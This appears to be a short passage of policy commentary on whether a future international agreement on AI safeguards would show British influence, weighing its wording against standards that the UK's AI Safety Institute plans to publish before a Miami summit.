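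An agreement on safeguards could also be a misleading sign of British influence, since governments might reach one after a disastrous attack whoever held the presidency. In that case Britain's influence would show in the wording, which anyone could compare with the standards that AISI plans to publish before the Miami summit. The sherpas' drafts in March 2027 should be the first indication of how much of AISI's work has been kept.
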